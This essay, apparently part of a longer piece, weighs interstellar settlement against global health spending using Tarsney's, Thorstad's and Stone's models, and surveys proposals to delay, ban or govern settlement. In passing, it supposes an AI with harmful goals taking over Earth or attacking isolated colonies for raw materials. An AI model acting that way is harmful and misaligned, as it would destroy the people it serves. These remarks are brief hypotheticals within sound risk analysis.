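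The other option is research to prevent pandemics that could cause human extinction. Tarsney's deliberately low estimate of its effect supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the hours humanity will work in that time. Spending it on this research therefore raises the chance of survival by two trillionths of that percentage point, or 1 in 50 trillion.

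The models count benefits starting in 3022, a thousand years after the assumed present of 2022. From then on, two kinds of event could cancel the effect of the research. A new catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or another civilisation could have taken humanity's place if humans had died out, so saving them would make no further difference. In the models, such events occur at a constant rate r per year, so the chance that none has occurred after t years is e^(−rt).

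In the steady-state model, humanity stays on Earth and produces the same value every year:

- value of the research = p × v₁ × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r

Here p is the 1-in-50-trillion increase in the chance of survival, and v₁ is the value of a year on Earth, 6 billion healthy life-years. T is 500 million years, roughly the soonest that a brighter Sun might make Earth uninhabitable.

In the cubic growth model, people also settle other stars. They spread in every direction at an average speed s, starting in year t_l. The settled region is a sphere, so the number of stars in it grows with the cube of time:

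- stars settled by year t = (4/3)π × d × s³ × (t − t_l)³
- value of the research = p × ∫ (v₁ + v₂ × stars settled by year t) × e^(−rt) dt

The integral runs from year 0 of the model until the last stars burn out, in about 10^14 years. The number of stars per cubic light-year, d, is 0.000022 out to 130,000 light-years, which covers the whole Milky Way, and far lower beyond that. An average star supports 300 million people, so v₂ is 300 million healthy life-years a year. Tarsney set s at 0.1c and t_l at zero, so settlement begins in 3022.

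The settlement part has a simple solution if one ignores the end date and the edge of the Galaxy. Let u be the time since settlement began, t − t_l. Then e^(−rt) equals e^(−r × t_l) × e^(−ru), and the integral of u³ × e^(−ru) from zero to infinity is 6 ÷ r⁴. This gives:

- settlement value = 8π × p × v₂ × d × s³ × e^(−r × t_l) ÷ r⁴

When r is 0.0001, the formula gives 3.32 times the benchmark, which matches Tarsney's published result. The table shows his results for other rates, as multiples of the benchmark.

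| Cancelling events per year (r) | Earth only | With settlement at 0.1c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 47 million |

In most of the table, making cancelling events ten times rarer multiplies the settlement value by 10,000. The effect is smaller in the last row because the settlers have time to fill the Galaxy and must then cross nearly empty space to reach more stars.

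With settlement, the research beats the health programme if r is below about 0.000135, or 1.3% a century. Without settlement, r must be below 0.000000012, or about one in a million a century. Tarsney considers this second figure extremely demanding, since the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might alone exceed it. On his cautious assumptions, the possibility of reaching the stars greatly affects what a donor should do now.

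### Speed and delay

In the formula, slow interstellar expansion reduces the value of settlement far more than a late start does. The value is proportional to the cube of speed, so settlers who spread a tenth as fast produce a thousandth of the value. With r at 0.0001, starting 500 years later multiplies the value by e^(−0.05), a loss of about 5%. Tarsney found that such a delay lowers the threshold for r only from 0.000135 to 0.000133. Even a delay of 10,000 years would leave 37% of the value and a threshold of about 0.000104.

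The next table applies both parts of the model to slower settlement.

| Speed of settlement | Value at r = 0.0001, as a multiple of the benchmark | Research wins if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 3.3 | 0.000135 |
| 0.01c | 0.0034 | 0.000024 |
| 17 km/s | 0.00012 | 0.0000005 |
| No settlement | 0.00012 | 0.000000012 |

Tarsney says that at Voyager 1's speed the two models are essentially identical unless r is very small. This matches the table, where the bottom two rows have the same value at r = 0.0001. But a very safe civilisation has millions of years to reach more stars, so settlement makes a difference even at Voyager's speed, and the threshold for r is about 40 times as high as with no settlement.

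An average speed of 0.1c is optimistic even if ships can fly that fast, because s includes stops. With the 10-light-year hops and 5,000-year pauses of the earlier Galaxy-crossing example, ships flying at 0.1c would expand the settled region at only 0.002c. The settlement value would fall by a factor of about 130,000, and the threshold for r would fall to about 0.000007. The model also assumes that each star reaches its full population as soon as settlers arrive, which overstates the gains. But it understates the early gains by treating the Galaxy's stars as evenly spread through a huge sphere, when they are more crowded near the Sun.

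The cubic growth model assumes that a surviving humanity will settle the stars. To allow for doubt about this, we can multiply the settlement value by the probability that settlement happens. In the previous calculation from the absence of alien visitors, someone who began with a 20% belief that interstellar travel would never be practicable might end with 38%. That would reduce the settlement value by 38%, about as much as slowing the settlers from 0.1c to 0.085c. Even if settlement had only a 1% chance of happening, the research would still have the higher expected value when r is below about 0.00004. The claim that people will probably never reach the stars is therefore not enough to support premise 5, which in this model requires either an extremely small chance of settlement or a fairly high r.

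### Tiny probabilities

Nobody knows what r will be after 3022. Tarsney thinks it is probably below 0.01, but he sees no clear reason to rule out values so low that cancelling events would almost never happen. This uncertainty favours the research, because its value rises steeply as r falls. He suggests that a reasonable person should give settlement at least a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, give at least the same chance to r being 0.000001 or lower. The combined probability is one in a million, and multiplying it by the 47 million in the results table makes the research worth about 47 times as much as the health programme.

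He then adds a one-in-a-million chance that settlers will surround stars with energy collectors and use the power to run 10^25 happy digital minds per star. This makes the research worth more than 100 billion times as much as the health programme.

This is hard to take as practical advice. The million dollars has only a 1-in-50-trillion chance of preventing extinction, and most of the expected value may come from cases where several other unlikely things also happen. Tarsney says the combined probability could be 10^-18 or less. A donor who followed the calculation would almost certainly achieve nothing, while the health programme would very probably save hundreds of people.

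Philosophers call a willingness to accept such gambles "fanaticism". The standard example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. However little you believe the promise, the stranger can raise the reward until the expected value of handing over the wallet exceeds the value of keeping it.

In 2022 Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry examined a draft of the paper as a "red team", a group that looks for flaws. They argued that the model applies this reasoning only in part. It gives great weight to an unlikely future of digital minds around distant stars, but leaves out even stranger possibilities, such as a mugger who is telling the truth or a religion that is right about infinite rewards. If expected value is the only guide, those possibilities should outweigh everything in the model, including the speed of starships.

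The objection is a good reason to distrust a recommendation that depends on a probability of 10^-18, but it doesn't show that every argument from the far future depends on one. Tarsney notes that a more hopeful person might think $1 million could cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million, and that fast, safe and populous settlement is more likely than not. To prefer the health programme, that person might have to ignore probabilities of one in 100 million or higher, roughly the odds of a lottery jackpot. At the other extreme, an anonymous reviewer suggested that the chance of settlement at 0.8c, or of stars that support so many digital minds, might be as low as 10^-1000. Tarsney thought this overconfident, and he was surely right. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations suggest that known physics allows both the speed and the collectors, and nobody knows enough about the far future to be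 that certain.

Friedman and colleagues also objected that the model applies r only after the first 1,000 years, so it assumes that the research has a lasting effect until then. The objection is partly fair. The figure of 1 in 50 trillion is meant to be the change in the chance of surviving the whole period, so in principle it already allows for other disasters. But it is based on a guess about what humanity could achieve by devoting itself entirely to survival, rather than on an estimate of the dangers. If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, then even if someone prevents a catastrophe this century, humanity has only a 13% chance of surviving the next nine.

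Their third objection concerns futures that are worse than nothing. To add up his small chances, Tarsney must assume that futures less valuable than his digital paradise are not bad on average. A future with as much suffering as the paradise has happiness would outweigh the modest future of 300 million people per star even if it were less than a trillionth as likely. Friedman and colleagues do not think this reverses his conclusion, but it does mean that people concerned with the far future should try to influence whether settlement would be good as well as whether humanity survives.

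### Persistent risk

Many people who want to reduce existential risk believe it is high. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this belief weakens their case, because a civilisation in constant danger has little future to protect.

His simplest model gives each century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, R. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − R) ÷ R. The future is worth only four centuries of human life if R is 20%, but 999 centuries if R is 0.1%.

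Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. The higher risk falls by two percentage points and the lower by only a fifth of a point, but the future being protected is shorter in the riskier world, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Settlement raises the value of reducing risk, but much less for an endangered civilisation than for a safe one. If value grows with the cube of time from now on, Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 present-day centuries when the risk per century is 20%, and 75 million when it is 0.2%. A delay before the growth begins would reduce both figures, but the first far more, because the chance of surviving ten centuries to launch the first ship is 11% at the higher risk and 98% at the lower.

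Forecasts of this kind of risk vary widely. Rendall notes in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. If that rate lasted for ever, Tarsney's research project would be worth about 1/2,900 as much as the health programme, even if settlement spread at a tenth of the speed of light.

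The best reply to Thorstad's argument is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which he traces to Carl Sagan. It holds that new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but that the risk will fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table gives his estimates of the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period. The unit is the value of one present-day century, and the estimates assume that the value of a century does not grow over time.

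| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The danger has to end fairly soon, and the risk after that has to be very low. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom or wealth would do this, and he also considers whether space settlement would.

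### Settlement as protection

A species that lives around many stars can survive the loss of any one planet. Sagan thought this the most practical reason for a civilisation to travel in space. Thorstad replies that settlement protects people mainly from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters, which are a small part of the danger. He uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which put natural existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and total existential risk at 1 in 6. Most of the total comes from human inventions, such as engineered diseases and AI with harmful goals. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists would stop a machine capable of taking over the Earth. He accepts that settlements light-years apart might have time to prepare for a threat, but says they will not exist for many millennia.

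Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, answers that distance would protect at least some settlements. War between stars would be slow, difficult and probably pointless. A harmful computer program or ideology could travel at the speed of light, but it would need a receiver to do any harm. Some groups would leave the Earth to get away from everyone else, and might refuse all contact. Humanity would still have a long future if only a few settlements survived.

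A reader of the post objected that an AI determined to kill everyone would not need a receiver, because it could send an automated weapon. Such a weapon would be much easier to send than a colony, since it would need no life support. Rendall replied that anyone who sent one would need strange motives, and that the defenders might see it coming. The reader answered that an AI might attack even an isolated colony for its raw materials.

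The reader has the better argument about planets, because present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, so the solar system offers few hiding places. But Rendall has the better argument about stars. Scattered interstellar settlements would be much harder to destroy, because an attacker would have to find and defeat every one of them.

But Rendall's argument is about what happens once the settlements exist, whereas Thorstad asks whether humanity will last that long. Thorstad's table suggests that the wait could be longer than he implies. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries and settlement then lowers the risk to 0.01% a century, cutting today's risk by a tenth is still worth 27 centuries. If the risk falls only to 1%, or if the wait lasts 50 centuries, the same action is worth less than half a century. The case for settlement as protection therefore depends on reaching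 the stars within about a thousand years, unless something else makes the Earth much safer first.

That conclusion applies only to people who put the present extinction risk near 20% a century. Someone who thinks it is 0.2% can expect humanity to survive a wait of many thousands of years.

### The case without settlement

Humanity could have a very long future even if no one ever leaves the solar system. At the present rate of 6 billion healthy life-years a year, 500 million years on Earth would add up to 3 × 10^18, about ten million times the total that everyone alive today can expect.

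Such totals can mislead. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) shows this with an estimate from Bostrom (2013), which assumes that a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, making 10^16 lives of a century each. Cutting the risk of losing this future by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. That cut is harder to achieve than it sounds, because it applies to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk must stay below about two in a million every century, which no one now alive can arrange.

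A high background risk also makes each precaution less valuable. Thorstad reworked a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and in one of their models the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the total risk of extinction is 20% a century and the money reduces only this century's risk, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes. But with a total risk of 1% a century and the study's highest estimates of biological risk, the cost is $50 or less, which is better value than the health programmes even when counting only people on Earth.

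Some of the case does not depend on future generations at all. Friedman and colleagues include an imaginary sceptic who asks why anyone needs to discuss the year 3022, since extinction would also kill everybody alive now. With 7 billion people who have an average of 40 years left, the loss would be 280 billion healthy life-years. (The post says 28 billion, a slip in the multiplication.)

Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2003 for people who believe we have duties only to those who exist now or will exist anyway. He concluded that preventing extinction would be very important to them but would not outrank everything else, because poverty and disease cause losses on a comparable scale. Such people would also have more reason to hurry than Bostrom's utilitarians. If medicine might let someone alive today survive long enough to benefit from settlement, every year of delay means more people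 die before they can benefit.

The table shows how much $1 million must reduce the risk of extinction to match the health programme's 10,000 healthy life-years. The top row concerns extinction in the near future, and the other rows use Tarsney's models and the chance of surviving until 3022.

| What counts | Healthy life-years at stake | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 2.8 × 10^11 | 1 in 28 million |
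| Earth only, r = 0.0001 | 6 × 10^13 | 1 in 6 billion |
| Settlement at 0.01c, r = 0.0001 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 1 in 170 billion |
| Settlement at 0.1c, r = 0.0001 | 1.7 × 10^18 | 1 in 170 trillion |
| Earth only for 500 million years, r = 0 | 3 × 10^18 | 1 in 300 trillion |

A perfectly safe Earth would be worth more than a galaxy of settlements with r = 0.0001. Safety can therefore make up for failing to reach the stars, though no one knows how to make Earth that safe.

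Estimates of how much a given sum can reduce the risk of extinction vary as widely as estimates of the stakes. Benjamin Todd's estimate, cited by Tarsney, implies that $1 million could reduce the risk by 1 in 10 million, which would make preventing extinction worth nearly three times as much as the health programme, even if nobody born later counts. The writer Scott Alexander, quoted by Friedman and colleagues, thought that $30 million could probably do much better than a one-in-a-million reduction. A reduction of exactly one in a million would be 1 in 30 million per $1 million, almost exactly the break-even point if only people alive now count. The study by Millett and Snyder-Beattie implies a reduction per $1 million of anywhere from about 1 in a billion to about 1 in 16 trillion. If later generations on Earth count, the higher figure is enough to break even but the lower one is not.

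With r at 0.0001, the possibility of interstellar settlement would change the donor's decision only if $1 million reduced the risk by between 1 in 170 trillion and 1 in 6 billion. If $1 million buys a larger reduction, the donor should fund the research even if interstellar travel is impossible. If it buys a smaller one, the health programme is the better choice even if people will one day settle the Galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light.

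## Proposals for what to do now about other star systems

Governments and rocket companies have more reason than donors to consider whether people will ever reach the stars, because they may one day have to permit, fund or forbid a launch. Writers have advised them to leave the matter to later generations, to settle space early as insurance, to delay or ban settlement, or to agree on rules before anyone leaves. The advice depends on how soon the writer thinks a ship could leave and whether they think settlement would be good.

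### Leaving it to later generations

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science journalist, argues in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever* that people should attend to the Earth. According to Undark's *A Skeptical Look at Grand Designs for the Future* (2025), he thinks Mars has too much radiation, too little gravity, no air and poisonous soil, and "would make Antarctica look like Tahiti". He considers other planets no better and other stars unimaginably distant. He concludes that nobody will go into space to raise families and build communities, "not now, not soon, and maybe not ever".

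Becker also objects to the priorities of people who want to go. He argues that nobody can know what conditions will be like in several centuries, so it is presumptuous to shape today's decisions around the people who will live then. He thinks such reasoning can also do harm now, and cites Beckstead's doctoral thesis, which argued that saving a life in a rich country probably has more effect on the far future than saving one in a poor country. The astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz told him that a backup for humanity is a "Get Out of Jail Free card" for people who would rather not deal with problems such as climate change.

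The comparison with Antarctica is good evidence that no refuge will be ready this century, as Queloz also argued. The argument from ignorance is less complete, because it counts against detailed plans for the year 3000 but is also a reason to avoid choices that later generations could not undo. Becker's advice preserves those generations' options only if nobody else makes an irreversible choice in the meantime.

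He has little fear of that, partly because he expects computing to reach physical limits soon. Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* (2025) reports that he also told a Harvard audience that people are wrong to believe language models are thinking. AI has advanced so much since then that this is a weak basis for expecting slow progress.

Ignoring other star systems would not free much money either. The money NASA spends each year on the two Voyagers could save about 2,000 lives if it went to vitamin A supplements instead. Those lives matter, but governments could find that money in many other places.

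### Delaying settlement to prevent war

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks settling space would make human extinction more likely. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he proposes that humanity give up settlements on Mars and the asteroids, along with large structures in space, for at least several centuries. Two reviews named after the book set out his reasons, one by the retired engineer Kenneth Roy (2020) and one by the planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2022):

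- **Weapons.** Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.
- **Rivalry.** Settlements might fight over resources, with one another or with the Earth.
- **Divergence.** Isolated settlers could evolve or engineer themselves into new species with no loyalty to ours.
- **Tyranny.** A world government with no outside enemies would have little need to concentrate force, but rivals in space would give it a reason to.

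Deudney would keep satellites that monitor arms treaties and the environment, and expand space science. He accepts that in the very long term people must leave the Earth to survive.

Roy adds starships to the list of weapons, but exaggerates in calling a space shuttle moving at 0.1c a planet killer. A 100-tonne shuttle would strike with the energy of about 11,000 megatons of TNT, compared with roughly 100 million for the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. But a 100,000-tonne ship at the same speed would carry about 11 million megatons, so any ship big enough for settlers could do terrible damage.

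Crawford agrees that over the next few centuries a malicious person using an asteroid as a weapon is probably more dangerous than a natural impact. He proposes a federal world government that includes the settlements from the start. He argues that distance is no obstacle because messages now cross the solar system faster than they crossed the thirteen American states in 1787. This is a good argument for Mars, but it fails for other stars, since sending a question to Proxima Centauri and getting an answer would take eight and a half years.

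The philosopher Émile P. Torres makes the interstellar version of the argument in a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures* and an article for Nautilus:

1. Settlers around different stars will change, through natural selection and by altering their own bodies and minds, until they no longer understand or trust one another.
2. Groups without trust arm themselves for defence, and each mistakes the other's defences for preparations to attack.
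3. On Earth, a state with a monopoly on force can stop this spiral. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes called such a state Leviathan.
4. No state could do this between the stars. A call for help from 20 light-years away would take 20 years to arrive, and a ship at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 to respond.
5. Threats of retaliation would not keep the peace either. With so many possible attackers, the victim might not know whom to punish.

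Torres concludes that settling space could raise the chance of human extinction, and that "every second of delayed colonization" is therefore desirable.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) objects that this argument shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. Hobbes's spiral begins when groups compete for scarce resources and each can reach the other. Settlements 200 light-years apart would share no resources and might hardly communicate, so they would have less to fight about than crowded nations on Earth.

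### Settling early as insurance

The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković wrote the fullest reply to Torres. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković, 2018), he argues that staying on one planet is the greater danger. A single biosphere is more fragile than several, and if a neutron star or black hole were heading for the solar system, only people who had settled elsewhere would survive.

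His best argument is that logistics would favor the defenders in an interstellar war. An invading fleet would arrive after years of travel with only what it had carried, while the defenders would have the resources of a whole planetary system and could destroy whatever the invaders had come to take. Anyone who wanted raw materials would do better to visit an undefended star. Even if settlers occupied 99% of the Galaxy's stars, at least a billion would remain unoccupied.

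Torres also raised the possibility of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and 6 × 10^50 joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns into energy.

He is less convincing about motives. He argues that aggression is a product of natural selection, so minds that no longer evolve that way will probably lose it. But the spiral Torres describes requires only fear, and peaceful minds could still fear neighbours they did not understand.

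Ćirković objects on political grounds that if diversity leads to war, diversity on Earth is more dangerous still, because enemies here live close together. Torres's reasoning would then justify suppressing diversity on Earth, which Ćirković finds repugnant. The parallel is imperfect, since police can reach a troublemaker on Earth within hours. Ćirković also notes that if other intelligent species exist, humans who stayed at home would leave the Galaxy to them. Earth would then be an easy target if weapons are as powerful as Torres fears.

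None of this shows that settlement is urgent. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate that the risk of extinction by asteroid is 1 in 100 million a year, and infers that humanity can survive on Earth for only a minuscule fraction of the planet's habitable future. At that rate, though, humanity would last 100 million years on average, a fifth of the 500 million that Tarsney allowed. Waiting another thousand years would add a 1 in 100,000 risk of extinction.

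The case for hurrying therefore depends on dangers that people create. If those dangers are as high as 20% a century, interstellar settlement would have to begin within about a thousand years to offer much protection. Settlements on Mars or the asteroids could come sooner but would protect people less.

### Suffering as a reason to wait

Settlement could also be peaceful and still go badly. Peppiatt, in *The Case Against The Stars*, a book written during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, considers what settlers might spread. The possibilities include factory farms on many planets, wild animals on worlds made habitable for them, brutal governments that no one could overthrow, and huge numbers of digital minds in misery. Peppiatt argues that nobody should take a step now if it meets four conditions:

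- It is effectively irreversible.
- It carries a real chance of catastrophe, even if nobody can estimate how bad the catastrophe would be.
- Nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions.
- Waiting would not sacrifice comparable benefits.

According to Peppiatt, founding self-sufficient settlements and seeding other planets with life meet all four criteria, so people should not start either until they can control the risks.

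The condition about waiting is the most open to dispute. Bostrom's arithmetic supports Peppiatt, since even a thousand-year delay loses very little, but only if humanity survives that long. If the risk of extinction is as high as 20% a century, humanity probably would not. Peppiatt could answer that extinct people cause no suffering, but this would persuade only readers who already think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happy lives.

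Brian Tomasik (2015), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, also expects that settling space would probably increase total suffering. But because many people care deeply about humanity's spread into space, he recommends working to make that future better rather than opposing settlement. This strategy is more practical, because a ban fails if one capable group ignores it, while research on preventing cruelty to animals or digital minds would be useful even if only some settlers applied it.

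### Stone's argument for a ban

Jordan Stone, a doctoral student, thinks settling other star systems could make extinction more likely even if no two settlements ever fought. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) describes disasters that a single settlement could start, deliberately or by accident, and that distance would not stop. One is a self-replicating probe designed to destroy every civilisation it finds. Another is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path.

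Suppose that each settled star system has a small chance p per century of starting such a disaster, and that N systems act independently. Then:

- chance of avoiding disaster for t centuries = (1 − p)^(N × t)

If p is one in a trillion, a civilisation around one star has an even chance of lasting 70 trillion years, while one that has settled 100 billion systems has an even chance of lasting about 700 years.

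Stone therefore proposes a ban on interstellar travel until people know how to govern a galaxy. Such a government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers. It would also have to be impossible to overthrow, know every route to disaster, watch for all of them and have the power to intervene. Stone admits that some of these requirements "basically describe God" and thinks only a superintelligent AI could come close to meeting them.

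Critics have replied that the argument depends on physically possible disasters, and nobody knows whether there are any. Stone gives vacuum decay a 50% chance of being possible, based on a survey, but the respondents thought it considerably less likely that anyone could trigger it. Stone answers that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics permit. But those laws also permit a black hole of 10^100 kg, which no technology could make because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kg to make it from.

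Another reply is that defenders would usually win. An attacker at Proxima would see the solar system as it was 4.25 years ago, and a laser beam would take another 4.25 years to arrive. In those 8.5 years, a space habitat accelerating at a millionth of 1 g could move more than 2 au from its expected position. Planets can't dodge like this, so the reply is stronger for people who live in habitats.

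The formula also treats the outcome of each settlement as independent of the others. The outcomes would not be independent if every craft carried the AI nightwatchman that Forethought proposed, or if advanced civilisations tended to reach the same moral conclusions.

Stone raises this last possibility in a follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), which is much less alarming than the original essay. Stone puts the chance that such disasters are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day". Stone originally expected attackers to have the advantage in wars between star systems, but now expects physics to favour defenders. The follow-up also calls detailed plans premature and recommends working on AI safety first.

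Even a 20% chance would be a serious reason for caution before settling billions of stars. It is a weaker reason to ban the first few voyages, since the danger comes mainly from the number of independent settlements. Stone accepts that a slow early ship might not commit anyone to later settlements, because faster ships could overtake it.

### The Outer Space Treaty

The main law that would apply to a launch today is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. More than 110 states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China. Its most relevant rules are:

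- All states are free to explore and use outer space, and must do so for the benefit of all countries.
- No state may appropriate any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means.
- No state may station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space.
- States are responsible for what their companies and citizens do there, and must authorise and supervise them.

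The treaty has no outer boundary, so its wording covers Proxima as well as the Moon, but it does not forbid settlement. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) describes the treaty as protecting one of humanity's few remaining commons, and warns that wealthy countries and corporations are trying to undo that protection.

The treaty does not settle whether a company may own what it mines. A 2015 American law allows US companies to do so, but other countries have disputed that reading of the treaty. It is also unclear when use becomes appropriation. For example, a company could cover Mercury with solar collectors without claiming to own the planet. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes pressing for an international understanding that such takeovers violate the treaty.

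Enforcement is also weak. The treaty has no court, and a member can withdraw with a year's notice. Settlers who declared independence might not consider themselves bound by it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 set stricter rules on using resources, but few states joined.

### Rules before the first launch

These gaps could start to matter within decades if AI speeds up technology as much as Forethought expects. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) gives two reasons to act early. First, a country or company that seized enough sunlight and raw material within the solar system could outgrow all the others without using force. Second, nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and the first division of them could last for a very long time. An equal division of the Galaxy would give everyone alive today between 12 and 50 stars.

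Ćirković's account of war supports the claim that early divisions would last. If defenders have an overwhelming advantage, whoever reaches a star system first can probably keep it, so an unfair division would be hard to correct.

Forethought would like to delay large-scale settlement and mining, and suggests several restrictions. Governments could require international approval before anyone claims or uses space resources, or agree on limits that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. New space laws could include a clause that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allows it only for verified scientific purposes. Forethought thinks such a clause could pass without much opposition, because hardly anyone now has plans that it would obstruct.

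One objection is that such rules are premature. Forethought says governments do not take the subject seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years is vanishingly unlikely. People who wrote rules now would know little about the ships, the settlers or what either could do. Forethought responds by proposing that the rules expire unless governments renew them, perhaps every 20 years. It cites Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began in the 1960s under interim agreements, and their temporary status helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Permanent agreements took effect about nine years later.

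The harder objection is that nobody could enforce the rules. No one can recall a ship after it has left, but some projects would be impossible to hide before launch, such as Starshot's 100-gigawatt laser array or Daedalus's 50,000-tonne rocket. A 30-gram self-replicating probe would be much harder to spot, but the industry needed to launch it would still be detectable.

Detection is useless if the launching country refuses to stop. The states best able to reach the stars first would gain the most from having no rules, and the United States currently takes a permissive view of private mining in space. *Space governance*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that early work could shape a future in space, but that the path to making a real difference is much less clear than in the areas the organisation recommends most.

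These objections are stronger against a broad ban on space industry than against a clause about travel beyond the solar system. A broad ban would cost a great deal and tempt many people to break it. The clause might fail, but it would cost almost nothing in the meantime.

### Telescopes and nearby probes

Science is the least controversial thing to do now. Deudney wants more of it, Forethought's clause could exempt it, and Peppiatt's argument applies only to irreversible steps such as founding settlements.

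Telescopes can study the planets of other stars without anyone travelling to them. The European Southern Observatory is building one in Chile with a mirror 39 metres wide, which may be able to separate Proxima b's light from its star's and search it for gases such as oxygen. The planet would still look like a single point. A telescope observing at a wavelength of one micrometre would have to be nearly 4 km wide to show an Earth-sized planet at Proxima's distance as a disc, and nearly 400 km wide to produce a picture of it 100 pixels across.

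The Sun could take the place of such a telescope. Its gravity bends passing light inwards, an effect called gravitational lensing, and the focal distance follows from the angle:

- bending angle at the Sun's edge = 4GM ÷ (c² × R) = 8.5 millionths of a radian
- distance at which the rays meet = R ÷ angle = 82 billion km, or about 550 au

Here G is the gravitational constant, and M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. A craft at least 550 au away, on the opposite side of the Sun from a planet, would detect the planet's light as a ring around the Sun, amplified by a factor of up to about 100 billion. At 650 au, the image of an Earth-sized planet orbiting Proxima would be about 31 km across. The craft would have to block the Sun's light and move within the image, measuring one spot at a time. It could study only one planetary system, because the image of another star's planets would form in a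 different direction.

A craft travelling at Voyager 1's speed would take about 150 years to reach 550 au. Getting there in 30 years would require 87 km/s, about five times that speed. A mission to the lens would therefore give engineers a reason to beat a speed record that has stood since 1980.

A simpler probe could go part of the way. In 2021 the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published a study of one that would travel at about 7 au a year, twice Voyager 1's speed, and work for 50 years. It would measure the gas and dust that a starship's shield would have to withstand, and show whether modern electronics last as long as Voyager's.

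All of this would be worth knowing even if nobody ever left the solar system, but some of it would be expensive to find out. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion, so large projects of this kind must compete with health programmes and other public spending.

### How the timetable affects each proposal

The table compares what each proposal assumes about settlement and how well it holds up on two different timetables.

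| Proposal | Assumed value of settlement | If ships can leave within decades | If ships are a thousand years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to later generations | Doubtful | Risky, because whoever launches first decides for everyone | Sound |
| Settle early as insurance | Very high | At its strongest | Too late for present dangers, except within the solar system |
| Delay for several centuries | Dangerous now, necessary eventually | Needs an agreement soon | Happens anyway for the stars, but still needs an agreement for Mars and the asteroids |
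| Ban until safe | Probably bad without strong controls | Urgent | Premature |
| Agree rules first | Good or bad, depending on the rules | At its most useful | Useful mainly within the solar system |
| Telescopes and nearby probes | None needed | Useful | Useful |

An interstellar ban or treaty clause adopted now would be useful mainly if ships could leave fairly soon. If the first launch is a thousand years away, the rule would have to last about 17 times as long as the Outer Space Treaty has so far, and people living closer to the time of launch could write a better one. Rules for the solar system don't have this weakness, because companies already want to mine the Moon and asteroids.

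Nobody knows which timetable is right. Stone cites forecasts from the website Metaculus that give a 25% chance of an interstellar mission by 2116, a 50% chance by 2248, and at least a 25% chance that the first will come after 2500. A 25% chance of a launch within 90 years justifies adding an undemanding, renewable clause to the next space treaty. But it is too uncertain to justify giving up settlements and industry in the solar system, which would have other uses long before anyone built a starship.
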